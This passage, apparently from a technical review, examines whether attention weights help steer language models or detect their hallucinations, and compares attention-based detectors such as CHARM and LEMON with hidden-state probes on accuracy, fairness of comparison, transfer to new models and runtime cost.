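| Gemma 3 12B | CounterFact | 45.3 | 68.3 | 98.9 |
| Qwen3 4B | Pronouns | 90.5 | 94.6 | 93.3 |
| Qwen3 14B | Pronouns | 98.2 | 90.9 | 98.5 |
| Gemma 3 12B | Pronouns | 95.0 | 68.0 | 97.2 |

PASTA lowered the pronoun score in both larger models. SEKA depended on choosing the right heads and directions. With random directions and no selection of heads, Qwen3 4B's pronoun score fell to 37.0, although its CounterFact score still rose to 86.1. It is evidently easy to make a model repeat a highlighted statement, so CounterFact gains are weak evidence that a method helps with harder tasks.

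In a test closer to ordinary question answering, Li and colleagues gave Qwen3 models 30 passages, only one of which contained the answer. Models often miss an answer in the middle of a long prompt, and steering attention towards the middle passages with SEKA helped them find it substantially more often. Weak attention to the right passage may therefore cause some of these errors. But steering towards all 30 passages sometimes made the problem slightly worse, and PASTA generally lowered accuracy wherever it was applied. A user who doesn't know roughly where the answer is would therefore gain little from steering.

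Extra attention to one part of a prompt leaves less for the rest, which causes side effects. With PASTA, GPT-J produced valid JSON in 91.5% of cases, up from 28.8%, but the share with the right answer inside fell from 25.1% to 18.6%. When SpotLight strongly steered Llama 3 8B towards an instruction to sound sad, the model expressed sadness but did not answer the question of how to define art. *Don't Lose Focus* (2026) found that fewer than 30 of about 250 tokens received 80% of the attention, and suggests that shifting attention away from them may be why steering harms performance on other tasks.

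### Would more attention to a name correct a closed-book error?

Guardieiro and colleagues tested Llama 3 8B on closed-book questions from TriviaQA, using an instruction that asked for the correct answer. Accuracy was 52% in all three conditions: without the instruction, with it, and with InstABoost raising attention to it. Accuracy was 46% with PASTA and 43% with SpotLight, but each figure has a margin of error of about ten percentage points, so these drops could be chance. On TruthfulQA, where the model chose between a true answer and a plausible false one, adding an instruction raised accuracy from 66% to 73%, and InstABoost did not raise it further.

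Raising attention to an instruction to be correct is a weak test of whether attention matters for recall, because the instruction contains no information about the answer. A better test would raise attention to the name in the question, but none of the experiments with PASTA, SEKA or InstABoost did this on closed-book questions.

If the model hasn't learned the name, there is little reason to expect more attention to it to correct the error. In the account that Yuksekgonul and colleagues draw on, the MLPs supply the fact at the name's tokens and attention only moves it. Suppose the transformed value of an unfamiliar name has a length of 0.5. Even with all of the head's attention on the name, the contribution would have a length of only 0.5, compared with 3.8 for "James" in the first section's example, and it still wouldn't contain the missing fact. It might contain a hint about the name's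 language, and more attention could then simply raise the probability of a guess.

Changing attention can make answers more truthful even when the change doesn't target a name. *ART* (2026) improved truthfulness in question answering by changing early-layer heads that spread their attention evenly so that they attend only to neighbouring tokens. This is evidence that attention patterns affect factual errors, but it doesn't show that weak attention to the name causes them.

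Raising attention to a name is more likely to correct an error when the model has stored the fact but fails to retrieve it. The small Qwen model in *Understanding New-Knowledge-Induced Factual Hallucinations in LLMs* would be a good test case, because its attention to familiar names fell after it was trained on unfamiliar people. Its attention to names was strongest in layers 12 to 24 of 28. Researchers could raise attention in those layers without further training, and if the right answers came back, weak attention would have been at least part of the cause of the errors.

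## Does attention add anything to a probe on the hidden states?

Adding attention weights to hidden states improves error detection on some tasks but not on others. *Neural Message-Passing on Attention Graphs for Hallucination Detection* (Frasca, Bar-Shalom and colleagues, 2025) provides the most direct comparison. On arithmetic errors, a detector that used both reached an AUROC of 0.81, against 0.78 for a hidden-state probe. The detector also used more tokens than the probe, which may explain much of its advantage. When the model answered from a document, attention alone did better than the combination.

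Most earlier comparisons tested attention against hidden states without combining them. Lookback Lens and the hidden states performed about equally well on marked phrases, the results in *AggTruth* varied between models, and Yuksekgonul and colleagues didn't compare SAT Probe with a hidden-state probe. A detector that only matches a probe could still be useful if it caught different errors. Beating a weak probe also doesn't mean a detector would add anything to a strong one.

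### What one hidden state leaves out

In principle, the attention weights contain nothing that isn't already in the hidden states. Each layer computes its weights from the hidden states that the previous layer produced, using fixed query and key matrices. Anyone who had those matrices and the hidden state of every token could recompute every weight. If H is the full set of hidden states, A is the attention weights and Y is whether the answer is right, then:

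A = f(H), so P(Y | H, A) = P(Y | H)

An ideal classifier with all the hidden states would therefore gain nothing from the weights.

Most probes use only a small fraction of the hidden states. They usually take the hidden state of one token, often the last, after one layer. In a model with 32 layers, a prompt and answer totaling 200 tokens produce 6,400 hidden states, and such a probe uses one of them.

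As an invented example of what this can miss, suppose a head updates the last token by attending to a film's title and a comma. Each hidden state has three entries. The value matrix uses only the first two, and the key matrix uses only the third. If the last token's query is 1, the score for each attended token equals the third entry of its hidden state.

| | Prompt A | Prompt B |
|---|---|---|
| Hidden state of the title | (1, 2, 3.0) | (1, 2, 0.8) |
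| Hidden state of the comma | (1, 2, 0.8) | (1, 2, 3.0) |
| Attention to the title | 0.9 | 0.1 |
| Attention to the comma | 0.1 | 0.9 |
| Update to the last token | (1, 2) | (1, 2) |

The title and the comma have the same value vector, so which one gets more attention makes no difference to the last token. If the last token's hidden state was the same in both prompts before this layer, a probe on that token after the layer gives the same output for both. SAT Probe would record 0.9 for one prompt and 0.1 for the other.

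The difference in attention also can't affect the answer through this update, because the last token receives the same vector in both cases. It could still predict errors, for example if the third entry is larger for titles the model knows well. Weak attention would then be a sign of an unfamiliar title, not the cause of the mistake.

In practice, different tokens rarely have identical value vectors, so a change in attention usually affects the last token's hidden state. But each layer adds the outputs of all its heads and its MLP to that state, which can make the effect hard to isolate.

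### Why a linear probe can't reconstruct the weights

Giving a linear probe the hidden states of more tokens doesn't fully solve the problem. An attention score depends on a product of two hidden states:

qᵢ · kⱼ = (xᵢ W_Q) · (xⱼ W_K)

A linear probe multiplies each entry by a fixed coefficient and adds the results, so it never multiplies an entry of one hidden state by an entry of another. To see why this matters, suppose the query and the key are single numbers that can each be 1 or −1. The score is 1 if they match and −1 if they don't. A linear probe with coefficients a and c and constant b gives these outputs:

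| Query | Key | Attention score | Probe's output |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | b + a + c |
| −1 | −1 | 1 | b − a − c |
| 1 | −1 | −1 | b + a − c |
| −1 | 1 | −1 | b − a + c |

The outputs for the two matches add up to 2b, and so do the outputs for the two mismatches, so no choice of coefficients can give both matches a higher output than both mismatches. The softmax complicates this further, because each attention weight also depends on the scores of all the other tokens.

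A larger network could learn to compute the attention weights from the hidden states. But for a single head of Llama-2 7B, it would have to learn the equivalent of two matrices with about 524,000 entries each, often from only a few thousand labelled answers. Attention features can therefore help in practice, even though they add no information beyond what the hidden states contain.

### CHARM: attention and hidden states in one network

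Frasca and colleagues tested the combination with a detector called CHARM. It treats tokens as points in a network and links two tokens if any head gives an attention weight above 0.05 from one to the other. Each link stores the weights from all the heads. Each token stores its attention to itself and, in one version, its hidden state after layer 24. CHARM then updates every token using the tokens it is linked to:

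new features of token i = U(hᵢ, Σⱼ M(hᵢ, hⱼ, aᵢⱼ))

Here hᵢ and hⱼ are the features of the two tokens, aᵢⱼ is the list of attention weights between them, and U and M are small networks trained on labelled answers. The sum runs over the earlier tokens that token i attends to. M also receives a marker for whether token j belongs to the prompt or the answer. With this marker, CHARM can approximate the lookback ratio as closely as needed, and can also learn other ways to use the weights.

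Frasca and colleagues ran tests on five tasks. Two had source documents, and for these they reused the Llama-2 7B answers and labels from the Lookback Lens experiments and scored each token separately. The other three were questions about films, sentences with an ambiguous pronoun that test for gender bias, and arithmetic problems, for which they scored each Mistral 7B answer as a whole. The table gives AUROCs, using the best of three layers for the hidden-state probe.

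| Task | Hidden-state probe | CHARM, attention only | CHARM, attention and hidden states |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions with documents | 0.730 | 0.748 | 0.722 |
| News summaries | 0.713 | 0.754 | 0.709 |
| Films | 0.770 | 0.803 | 0.797 |
| Pronouns | 0.766 | 0.704 | 0.778 |
| Arithmetic | 0.781 | 0.765 | 0.808 |

On the two tasks with documents, adding hidden states to attention lowered the AUROC by 0.026 and 0.045. Extra information can't hurt an ideal classifier, so the drop must come from training. Frasca and colleagues suggest that CHARM learned chance patterns in the hidden states. On pronouns and arithmetic, combining the two gave a higher AUROC than either alone. The combination beat the probe by only 0.012 on pronouns but by 0.027 on arithmetic, or 0.036 when CHARM used the last layer's hidden states instead.

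This doesn't show that attention was responsible. On the last three tasks, the probe used one token's hidden state, while CHARM used all the tokens and could combine them in nonlinear ways. The missing comparison is CHARM with hidden states and no attention at all.

The nearest substitute is a version of CHARM without links between tokens, which processes each token separately and then averages the results. It scored 0.806 on arithmetic, compared with 0.817 for the best version with links, so more than two-thirds of CHARM's lead over the probe remained. On news summaries, removing the links lowered the score from 0.754 to 0.708, so attention between tokens seems to matter much more there. The version without links could still use each token's attention to itself, so it doesn't completely isolate the hidden states.

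How a detector summarises attention also matters. LapEigvals, which uses the largest eigenvalues of each attention map, scored below the best hidden-state probe on films, pronouns and arithmetic. But CHARM, using only attention, beat the same probe on films, so a poor result for one summary doesn't show that attention weights add nothing.

CHARM's experiments also offer some evidence about the suspected leak in the Lookback Lens tests, because Frasca and colleagues split the data so that no text appeared in both training and testing. On this split, the lookback ratio scored 0.719 on questions and 0.744 on summaries, close to the hidden-state probe's 0.730 and 0.713. In the original window tests, the hidden-state probe had scored about 0.10 higher than the lookback ratio when training and testing used the same task. The new scores are for single tokens and the old ones for eight-token windows,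 so they aren't directly comparable, but the lead should shrink if the original probes had memorised passages.

### Comparisons with attention entropy

*Hallucination Is Linearly Decodable from Mid-Layer Hidden States in Quantized LLMs* (Aiersilan, 2026) found a much larger advantage for hidden states. It compared a linear probe on the hidden states with attention entropy, which is higher when attention is more spread out, in three models of 7 to 8 billion parameters compressed to 4 bits per weight. Both methods used the last token of the answer. The ranges below cover the three models, with the best layer for each method.

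| Dataset | Linear probe | Attention entropy |
|---|---|---|
| TruthfulQA | 0.904–0.915 | 0.489–0.603 |
| HaluEval (with supporting text) | 0.997–0.998 | 0.866–0.941 |
| FEVER (claims about Wikipedia topics) | 0.921–0.960 | 0.580–0.686 |
| Synthetic statements | 0.998–1.000 | 0.639–0.774 |

The comparison gave the probe a large advantage. The probe learned thousands of coefficients from labelled answers, while the entropy score was a single number with no training. Aiersilan calculated the entropy of each head but then averaged over the heads, so a head whose entropy rises with errors could cancel out one whose entropy falls. Comparing the probe with a regression on the separate entropies would have been fairer.

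Aiersilan describes attention entropy as a complement to the probe when supporting text is available, but didn't test the two together. On HaluEval, where entropy worked best, the probe already scored 0.998, so there was almost no room for improvement. The entropy result came from the first layer, where attention depends only on which words appear and their positions, so it may partly reflect how many words the answer shares with the supporting text.

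The answers also came from the benchmarks rather than the models under test. A probe might therefore detect how a false answer was written, which is why Chuang and colleagues avoided HaluEval. *Are the Hidden States Hiding Something?* (Servedio, 2025) used two open models to re-examine earlier claims that hidden states encode factuality. The results only partly supported those claims, which remained difficult to extend to text written by models. Probe scores near 1.0 on supplied answers may therefore be weak evidence that a probe can detect a model's own errors.

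Ostmeier, Axelrod and colleagues (2026), in *Gradient-Stable Attention Heads Signal LLM Correctness*, obtained a much better result from a similar measure. For each token and head, they calculate how spread out the attention is:

spread = 1 − Σⱼ A(i, j)²

The spread is 0 if one token gets all the attention and 0.5 if two tokens share it equally. Ostmeier and colleagues averaged it over tokens and heads and treated a higher average as a sign of error. Across five datasets and five models with 1.7 to 32 billion parameters, this score reached an average AUROC of 0.736 without training. A hidden-state probe reached 0.739 when tested on a domain it wasn't trained on. The researchers conclude that training a probe helps within a domain but not on a new one.

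This is good evidence that attention can be competitive when no labels are available for the task. It doesn't show that combining attention with hidden states would beat using either alone. The hidden-state probe may also have been weak because it used the final layer. In Aiersilan's tests, linear probes on Llama and Mistral worked best in layers 13 to 18 of 32 on all three natural-language datasets.

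Ostmeier and colleagues expected attention to be more spread out in wrong answers because the spread also measures how easily further training could change a head's attention, so it should fall as a model learns a fact. They checked this using five versions of a 1-billion-parameter model saved at different points in its training. The spread fell on questions where the right answer had become much more probable, but only by 0.0035 relative to other questions. van Dijk, by contrast, found more cases of extremely concentrated attention in wrong answers. Both findings could be right, since averages and extremes can behave differently, but a detector that assumes errors shift every head's attention in the same direction may not work everywhere.

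Some studies combine attention with information from the hidden states, but they don't settle whether attention adds anything to a probe. *ICR Probe* (2025) compares the updates to a token's hidden state with the model's attention. Its detector still worked when a uniform distribution replaced the real attention, but it worked better with the real attention. *CrossHallu* (Alansari, Alkhorasani and Luqman, 2026) combines attention and token probabilities with measures of how much the hidden states change between layers. Both studies use summaries of the hidden states, so an ordinary probe on the hidden states themselves might already detect whatever attention added to those summaries.

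*EnsemHalDet* (2026) found that in vision-language models, detectors based on hidden states usually beat those based on attention heads. Combining the two helped only in some cases, including Qwen2.5-VL-7B and Pixtral-12B on one benchmark.

### Is the benefit from attention or from using more tokens?

An attention-pooling probe can help test whether attention adds anything, because it uses the hidden states of many tokens but none of the model's attention weights. If it improves on an ordinary probe as much as attention features do, the benefit of those features may come from covering more of the text.

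Miftakhova and Zaytsev compared a probe that uses learned pooling with a linear probe on the average hidden state of the prompt, before the model had answered. With the same labels, learned pooling scored higher in 14 of 15 combinations of model and dataset. The largest improvement in their results table was 18 points, for Qwen2.5-7B on the reading questions in SQuAD, where the AUROC rose from 0.586 to 0.770, although they report a maximum of 23 points in the text. The one exception was Qwen2.5-3B on HotpotQA, where learned pooling lowered the score from 0.569 to 0.544. Learned pooling also had no advantage on multiple-choice and yes/no questions.

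Both probes could use every token in the prompt, so the improvement came from weighting the tokens instead of averaging them. Part of it may also come from the choice of layer, since the linear probe used the last layer and the attention-pooling probe often worked best in intermediate layers.

The same pattern appears after the model has answered. In *MultiHaluDet* (2026), replacing learned attention over the hidden states with a plain average lowered the AUROC by 6% to 8%. *Weakly Supervised Distillation of Hallucination Signals into Transformer Representations* (Salehmohamed, Thakkar and colleagues, 2026) trained small transformers on the hidden states from all 32 layers of Llama-2 7B and up to 96 generated tokens, and they did better than MLPs that averaged over the tokens first. A transformer probe has its own attention layers, so it can also compute the products between hidden states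 that a linear probe can't.

Using more layers of a single token seems to help less. In *Cross-Layer Attention Probing for Fine-Grained Hallucination Detection*, Suresh, Aljundi and colleagues (2025) trained a small transformer on the final token's hidden states from every layer. Despite its name, the method doesn't use the model's attention weights either. When both probes were trained and tested on the model's most probable answers, it beat a linear probe on the last layer by 0.001 to 0.025, depending on the model, averaged over three sets of questions. The tasks differ from those in the pooling studies, so this is only a rough comparison.

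Changing the hidden state itself can also strengthen a probe. *Prompt Embedding Probes (PEP)* (Mrykhin and Malykh, 2026) inserts a few learned vectors into the model's input. These vectors change the hidden state that the probe uses, while the model's weights stay the same. The resulting probe beat an ordinary linear probe in eight of nine combinations of model and dataset. For Qwen3 32B on TriviaQA, the AUROC rose from 0.755 to 0.868.

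That gain of 0.113 is much larger than CHARM's 0.036 gain over a probe on arithmetic, though the models and questions differ. A linear probe can evidently be improved a lot without attention features. The most useful comparison would therefore be between attention-pooling probes with and without the model's attention weights, but none of these studies includes it.

### Do hidden states add much to the model's own output?

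A hidden-state probe is worth using only if it detects errors that the model's output doesn't already reveal. In *Correctness Is a Direction*, Armstrong, Ayoobi and colleagues (2026) averaged the difference between the hidden states for right and wrong answers to 50 questions, then scored new answers by how far their hidden states pointed in that direction. On science questions with Qwen2.5-1.5B, this gave an AUROC of 0.693, compared with 0.578 for the probability of the answer.

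The comparison favoured the hidden states, because the direction came from labelled examples while the probability score used none. It also used supplied answers rather than ones the model had written. When a model wrote five answers to each TriviaQA question, using the direction to choose among them gave 35.3% accuracy, slightly below the 36.0% for the model's default answer. Armstrong and colleagues attribute this to a difference in format, because they had taken the direction from short, uniform answers, while the model's own answers varied in length and wording.

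Li, Ma and Wang (2026), in *Detecting Errors in Large Language Model Responses*, built a much stronger baseline from the model's outputs. It combines five kinds of information: the answer chosen, its length and format, its text, the question, and signals from generation such as token probabilities and agreement between repeated answers. They trained a classifier on each kind, then a final classifier on the five resulting scores. To measure what the hidden states add, they added a hidden-state probe's score to the final classifier's inputs and changed nothing else.

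They tested this on cybersecurity questions. In one task, the model had to recall the identifier of a known attack technique or software weakness, and an identifier that didn't exist counted as an error. The other task was multiple choice. The table gives AUROCs, with 95% confidence intervals for the gain.

| Model and task | Outputs only | Hidden states only | Both | Gain over outputs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
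| Qwen2.5-7B, identifiers | 0.989 | 0.944 | 0.991 | 0.002 (0.001 to 0.003) |
| Llama 3.1 8B, identifiers | 0.971 | 0.915 | 0.975 | 0.004 (0.001 to 0.008) |
| Qwen2.5-7B, multiple choice | 0.820 | 0.829 | 0.849 | 0.029 (0.019 to 0.039) |
| Llama 3.1 8B, multiple choice | 0.747 | 0.792 | 0.806 | 0.060 (0.045 to 0.075) |

The hidden states added something in every case, but they added least where they scored highest on their own. On identifiers, the Qwen probe scored 0.944 by itself but added only 0.002, because the outputs already revealed nearly all the errors. Knowing only which identifier the model had produced gave an AUROC of 0.983. An attention detector with a high score could add just as little.

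The gain also depended on how complete the baseline was and on the type of probe. Llama usually explained its multiple-choice answers, and including the full explanation in the baseline reduced the gain from 0.060 to 0.039. When Li and colleagues replaced Qwen's linear probe with an MLP on the multiple-choice task, the gain fell from 0.029 to 0.005, with a confidence interval that included zero.

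Kazei found similarly small gains in small models. A hidden-state probe was 2.4 percentage points more accurate at predicting correctness than the best baseline built from features of the prompt, such as the question's category. On obscure questions alone, the probe was 2.5 points worse. Both differences were within the variation between test folds.

### What would a fair test look like?

Li and colleagues' design could test attention directly. Researchers would train a strong hidden-state probe, then compare a final classifier that uses only the probe's score with one that also uses an attention detector's score. The difference in AUROC between these nested models would be the gain from attention. Using two scores also avoids training a classifier on a thousand attention features and thousands of hidden-state entries together, which could easily lead it to learn chance patterns.

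That risk exists even when one set of features is small. *Temporal Multi-Signal Fusion for Token-Level Hallucination Detection* combined 16,384 hidden-state values from four layers with 33 engineered features, and the AUROC fell from 0.770–0.833 to 0.748–0.793. Without careful regularisation, such as a penalty on large coefficients, useful features could look harmful in a test like this.

Regularisation can also determine which method appears better. When Frasca and colleagues tuned its strength for Lookback Lens, the AUROC on news summaries rose from 0.719 to 0.744. This gain of 0.025 is about as large as many of the differences between attention and hidden states. Both models therefore need the same amount of tuning, on data outside the final test set.

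For a fair comparison, the attention probe and the hidden-state probe also need the same answers and access to the same tokens. In *AggTruth*, the hidden-state classifier averaged over the generated tokens in a window, so it never used the hidden states of the source passage. The attention features measured how the model attended to that passage, so they could do better just because the passage mattered. A fairer test would compare them with a probe that uses attention pooling over the hidden states of both the passage and the answer.

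Small gains also need a confidence interval, which a paired bootstrap can provide. It repeatedly resamples the test questions with replacement and calculates the AUROC of both detectors on each sample. The range of the differences shows how much the gain could vary by chance. Mrykhin and Malykh used this method, and their gain of 0.062 for Qwen3 8B on 1,319 maths problems had an interval from 0.011 to 0.117. With a few hundred test answers, a gain of 0.03 could easily be noise.

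Finally, a test should include a kind of question that neither detector was trained on, because rankings can change. In Frasca and colleagues' tests, detectors trained on questions with documents and tested on news summaries scored 0.686 with the lookback ratio, 0.641 with CHARM and 0.634 with hidden states. When the training and test data were swapped, CHARM scored 0.655, hidden states 0.638 and the lookback ratio 0.620. Mrykhin and Malykh trained on two datasets and tested on a third, and their linear probe scored only 0.51 to 0.57. Attention might be most useful under these conditions, but only if it improves a combined detector rather than just beating a probe that fails on the new data.

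The table compares the main studies on these points.

| Study | Model's attention weights | Nested comparison | Tuning | Uncertainty of differences | New domain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frasca and colleagues | Yes | Partial: no version with hidden states alone | All methods | Variation over three training runs | Yes, but not for the combination |
| Aiersilan | Yes | No | Entropy score untrained | Variation over three runs, probes only | No |
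| Ostmeier and colleagues | Yes | No | Main score untrained | Paired comparisons | Yes |
| Li and colleagues | No | Yes | All classifiers | Paired bootstrap | No |
| Mrykhin and Malykh | No | No | New method fully, linear probe only by layer | Paired bootstrap | Yes |

None of them meets every condition. Among those that tested attention, Frasca and colleagues come closest. Li and colleagues have the best design but tested only hidden states. Adding an attention score to Li and colleagues' final classifier would require recording the attention weights while the model answers, but no new method. If any gain from attention disappeared once the hidden-state probe could use every token, attention would be a convenient way to get information that a better probe can already find.

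## Can a detector be used on a new model, and at what cost?

A detector trained on one model's attention usually does little better than guessing on another model. Bar-Shalom and colleagues tested a classifier based on lookback ratios on models outside its training set, and its average AUROC was 0.515. Their own detector, LEMON, reached 0.694 by ignoring which head each attention weight comes from. Running LEMON slowed a 13-billion-parameter model by 6% to 8%. It also needs the attention weights, which closed models don't expose and some newer open models no longer compute in most of their layers.

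### Head 13 of layer 30

Bar-Shalom and colleagues found the mismatch between heads in the same positions in Llama-2 7B and Mistral 7B by comparing the two models' descriptions of The Lark, a restaurant in Santa Barbara. The source record listed it as closed on Mondays, but both models wrote that it was open Monday to Sunday. At the word "Sunday", head 13 of layer 30 had a lookback ratio near the maximum in Llama-2 and near zero in Mistral. The correlation of 0.04 mentioned earlier is for this word. For 104 unsupported words that both models wrote, the correlation averaged 0.07 and never exceeded 0.19.

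The words came at different points in different answers, so some of the mismatch could come from the sentences instead of the models. Within one model, though, heads clearly have roles that are stable on average and that a detector can learn. In *Role-Break in Attention Heads*, Wang, Jin and colleagues (2026) measured how each head in two vision-language models divides its attention among the system prompt, the image, the user's text and the answer so far. They split the tokens that matched the image into two random halves, and the heads' averages in one half correlated with those in the other at 0.9999 or higher. Averages vary less than values for single words, so the two sets of correlations aren't directly comparable.

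Those roles have no fixed position because a layer adds up the outputs of its heads, and a sum doesn't depend on order. If two heads in a layer swapped places, along with their matrices, the model would generate the same text. But a logistic regression's output does depend on the order. In the earlier example with two heads, the ratios were 0.2 and 0.5, the coefficients were 6 and −4, and the probability that the text was factual was 0.55. If the heads swapped places, the sum would be 3.0 − 0.8 + 1 = 3.2, and the probability for the same text would rise to 0.96.

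Layers have a fixed order, since each works on the output of the one before, but the same layer number can fall at a different relative depth in different models. Layer 24 is near the end of Qwen2.5 7B, which has 28 layers, but only 60% of the way through Llama-2 13B, which has 40.

One remedy is to match the heads first, as the regression from Llama-2 13B to the 7B model did for Lookback Lens. Bar-Shalom and colleagues tried a simpler method that needs no shared training examples. They paired layers at the same relative depth, then paired the heads whose average lookback ratios were most alike. This raised the average AUROC from 0.515 to 0.571. Heads with similar averages can still serve different functions, which may be why the gain wasn't larger.

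### How LEMON ignores the order of heads

LEMON treats tokens as points in a network, like CHARM, on which it builds. It merges all the prompt tokens into one point and each run of eight answer tokens into another, and drops weak attention links. It then applies the same small network f to the weights from every head in every layer, averages the results and turns the average into a risk score:

score = g( average over all layers and heads of f(attention weights of that head, token probabilities) )

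Here g is another small network. An average doesn't depend on order, so swapping heads can't change the score. The formula also works for any number of heads and layers.

LEMON applies f to each head's attention weight before averaging, and this order matters. Suppose one pair of heads gives the prompt 0.9 and 0.1 of their attention, and another pair gives it 0.5 each. Both pairs have an average weight of 0.5, so a detector that averaged first couldn't tell them apart. If f returns 1 for weights above 0.8 and 0 otherwise, the averages of f are 0.5 and 0. LEMON can therefore learn that extreme attention in a few heads is a warning, without identifying the heads.

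Ignoring the positions of heads and layers discards information that is useful to a detector for a single model. When Wang and colleagues shuffled the identities of the heads, their detector did substantially worse. But ignoring positions helps on new models. A version of LEMON that mixed information across heads and layers in a way that depended on their positions scored only 0.587.

### Results on six held-out models

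Bar-Shalom and colleagues trained each detector on RAGTruth data from five models and tested it on the sixth, holding out each model in turn. The table gives AUROCs averaged over RAGTruth's three tasks.

| Held-out model | Token probability | Lookback ratios | Lookback, heads matched | Hidden state | LEMON |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2 7B | 0.578 | 0.488 | 0.613 | 0.529 | 0.749 |
| Llama-2 13B | 0.523 | 0.539 | 0.542 | 0.525 | 0.755 |
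| Mistral 7B | 0.676 | 0.495 | 0.575 | 0.510 | 0.685 |
| Mistral Nemo 12B | 0.583 | 0.524 | 0.606 | 0.503 | 0.648 |
| Qwen2.5 3B | 0.616 | 0.543 | 0.501 | 0.493 | 0.662 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 0.611 | 0.500 | 0.587 | 0.522 | 0.663 |
| Average | 0.598 | 0.515 | 0.571 | 0.514 | 0.694 |

The training set included a related model from the same developer for each held-out model, which could have made the test easier. LEMON still averaged 0.669 when trained on one model and tested on the other five.

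Attention accounts for less of LEMON's lead than the table suggests, because LEMON also uses token probabilities and the token-probability baseline in the table is untrained. A small transformer trained on the same probabilities scored 0.645, so attention adds about 0.05 to a trained probability detector. Without token probabilities, LEMON scored 0.656, only slightly better than that transformer.

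People labeled the hallucinations for the two Llama-2 models and Mistral 7B, while Qwen2.5 32B labeled them for the other three models. LEMON's AUROC was higher than that of raw token probability by an average of 0.137 on the first group and 0.054 on the second. An audit of 90 responses found that the Qwen judge mostly erred by flagging statements that the source supported, such as a restaurant's free Wi-Fi. Such mistakes probably lower the measured AUROC, but the models in the two groups also differ, so the labels may not fully explain why LEMON's lead was smaller on the second group.

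LEMON's advantage depends on having no labels from the new model. With ten labelled examples, a classifier trained on LEMON's internal features beat one trained on lookback ratios by 0.022. With more examples, the two were about equal. Someone who can label a few dozen answers may do just as well with the simpler lookback-ratio classifier.

### Closed-book answers and stopping midway

Bar-Shalom and colleagues also applied the trained detectors, unchanged, to answers that ten other models gave from memory. LEMON was trained only on answers with a supplied source, but its AUROC averaged 0.677, compared with 0.538 for token probability. This suggests that contextual hallucinations and closed-book errors share some attention patterns. LEMON's AUROC ranged from 0.794 for SmolLM2 1.7B down to 0.551 for Phi-4-mini, where token probability did better. Each test set had only 53 to 100 answers, and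 none of the models was larger than about 7 billion parameters.

The task was to find the wrong words within an answer, so a detector could improve its score by learning that errors tend to come late. LEMON has one component that uses each token's position directly, and removing it lowered the main result only from 0.694 to 0.689. But attention weights also change as an answer grows, so the detector could still be inferring position from them.

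LEMON scores text as the model writes it, so a system can stop an answer when the risk passes a threshold and deliver only the text before that point. With Llama-2 13B held out, on questions with documents, using one such threshold cut the hallucination rate by more than 43% while still delivering 90% of the text on average. Users would have received 73% of the answers in full. LEMON performed best on this combination of model and task, with an AUROC of 0.851.

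A more complete measure plots the share of delivered text that is hallucinated against the share of text delivered, across every threshold. On a 100-point scale, the area under this curve averaged 8.9 for LEMON and 12.3 for token probability, and lower is better. For business descriptions by Qwen2.5 3B, both scored 19.8. Stopping generation also doesn't supply the right answer, and as with the flagged film questions, some alarms will interrupt correct text.

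### Can hidden states transfer as well?

The hidden-state result of 0.514 is a weak test of whether hidden states can transfer. Bar-Shalom and colleagues took hidden states from layer 24 of every model, padded them with zeros to 5,120 entries and compressed them to 128 numbers, without aligning them across models. There is no more reason to expect entry 500 of a Llama hidden state to match entry 500 of a Qwen hidden state than to expect head 13 in one model to match head 13 in the other.

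Alignment can make a large difference. Alpman and Altun (2026), in *Train Once, Transfer Where?*, ran 600 unlabelled sentences through pairs of models and found the rotation that best maps one model's hidden states onto the other's:

choose R to minimise Σᵢ |R aᵢ − bᵢ|²

Here aᵢ and bᵢ are the two models' hidden states for sentence i, after subtracting each model's average, and R can rotate vectors but not stretch them. A probe trained on one model can then be rotated in this way and used on the other model's hidden states. Across six models from four families, a simple probe distinguished true from false statements in TruthfulQA with an AUROC of 0.82 after transfer, compared with 0.87 for a probe trained on the target model.

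However, a statement's truth is the same for every model, while one model may correctly recall a player's birth year that another gets wrong. Alpman and Altun found that transfer was harder when labels depended on the model's behaviour. For predicting whether a model would change its answer to agree with the user, AUROC fell from 0.78 to 0.71 for the simple probe and from 0.82 to 0.62 for logistic regression. Closed-book errors also depend on the model, so a probe for them may lose accuracy when transferred.

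*CHORD* (Deng, Fang and colleagues, 2026) avoids alignment by training a network on the relations between hidden states, such as the distance between two tokens or two layers. On Llama and Qwen models whose whole family was left out of training, it averaged 0.79 to 0.83, including 0.83 on Llama 3.3 70B and 0.81 on Qwen3.5 35B. Ordinary hidden-state probes and the attention-based LapEigvals stayed close to 0.5. The training and test models answered questions from the same benchmarks, so some of CHORD's performance may come from learning which kinds of question are hard. The comparison also leaves out LEMON. Still, the results suggest that signals other than attention weights can carry over to new models, and that using attention isn't enough to make a detector transfer, since LapEigvals didn't.

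### The price of reading the weights

Running a model produces attention weights, but fast software doesn't keep them. FlashAttention, a widely used method, computes attention in small blocks and discards the weights after using them. Storing them would take about a gigabyte for one layer of 32 heads at 4,000 tokens, and doubling the text's length would quadruple that.

LEMON therefore has to use slower software that produces the full attention weights for every token. With Llama-2 13B, this software and the detector together added 2.6 milliseconds per token, or 6%, for the version in the table, and 8% for a more complex one. The detector itself took only 0.3 of the 2.6 milliseconds. Bar-Shalom and colleagues measured this on a single example, so the added time could be quite different on long documents. *COMPASS* (2025), which adjusts attention heads when it detects a high risk of hallucination,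 saves time by reading the weights only once every few tokens.

Many detectors need only a summary of the weights, and Volodichev, Savichev and colleagues (2026), in *FlashAttention with Statistics*, compute such summaries without storing the map. The basketball example from the first section shows how. Suppose the software processes "LeBron James" as one block and "professionally plays" as the next. It keeps one running total of e to the score for all tokens and another for the name only:

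| After block | Total for all tokens | Total for the name |
|---|---|---|
| LeBron James | 22.81 | 22.81 |
| professionally plays | 26.53 | 22.81 |

The name's share of attention is 22.81 / 26.53 = 0.86, and the software can discard the individual weights. In practice, it also rescales the totals to avoid very large numbers. The software can compute the lookback ratio and the entropy the same way. TOHA needs the whole attention map, because it searches for the shortest links between tokens. SAT Probe needs only the weights from one token to a few others, so it should take little compute to run this way, though Volodichev and colleagues didn't test it.

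Computing the summaries for five published detectors added 16% to the running time of Qwen3 8B at 2,000 tokens, but only 1.4% at 35,000. On one long example, storing the attention map added 501 milliseconds and 2.1 gigabytes, compared with 53 milliseconds and 23 megabytes for the new method. The software works on finished answers, so it can't yet stop a model partway through an answer.

### When the weights aren't available

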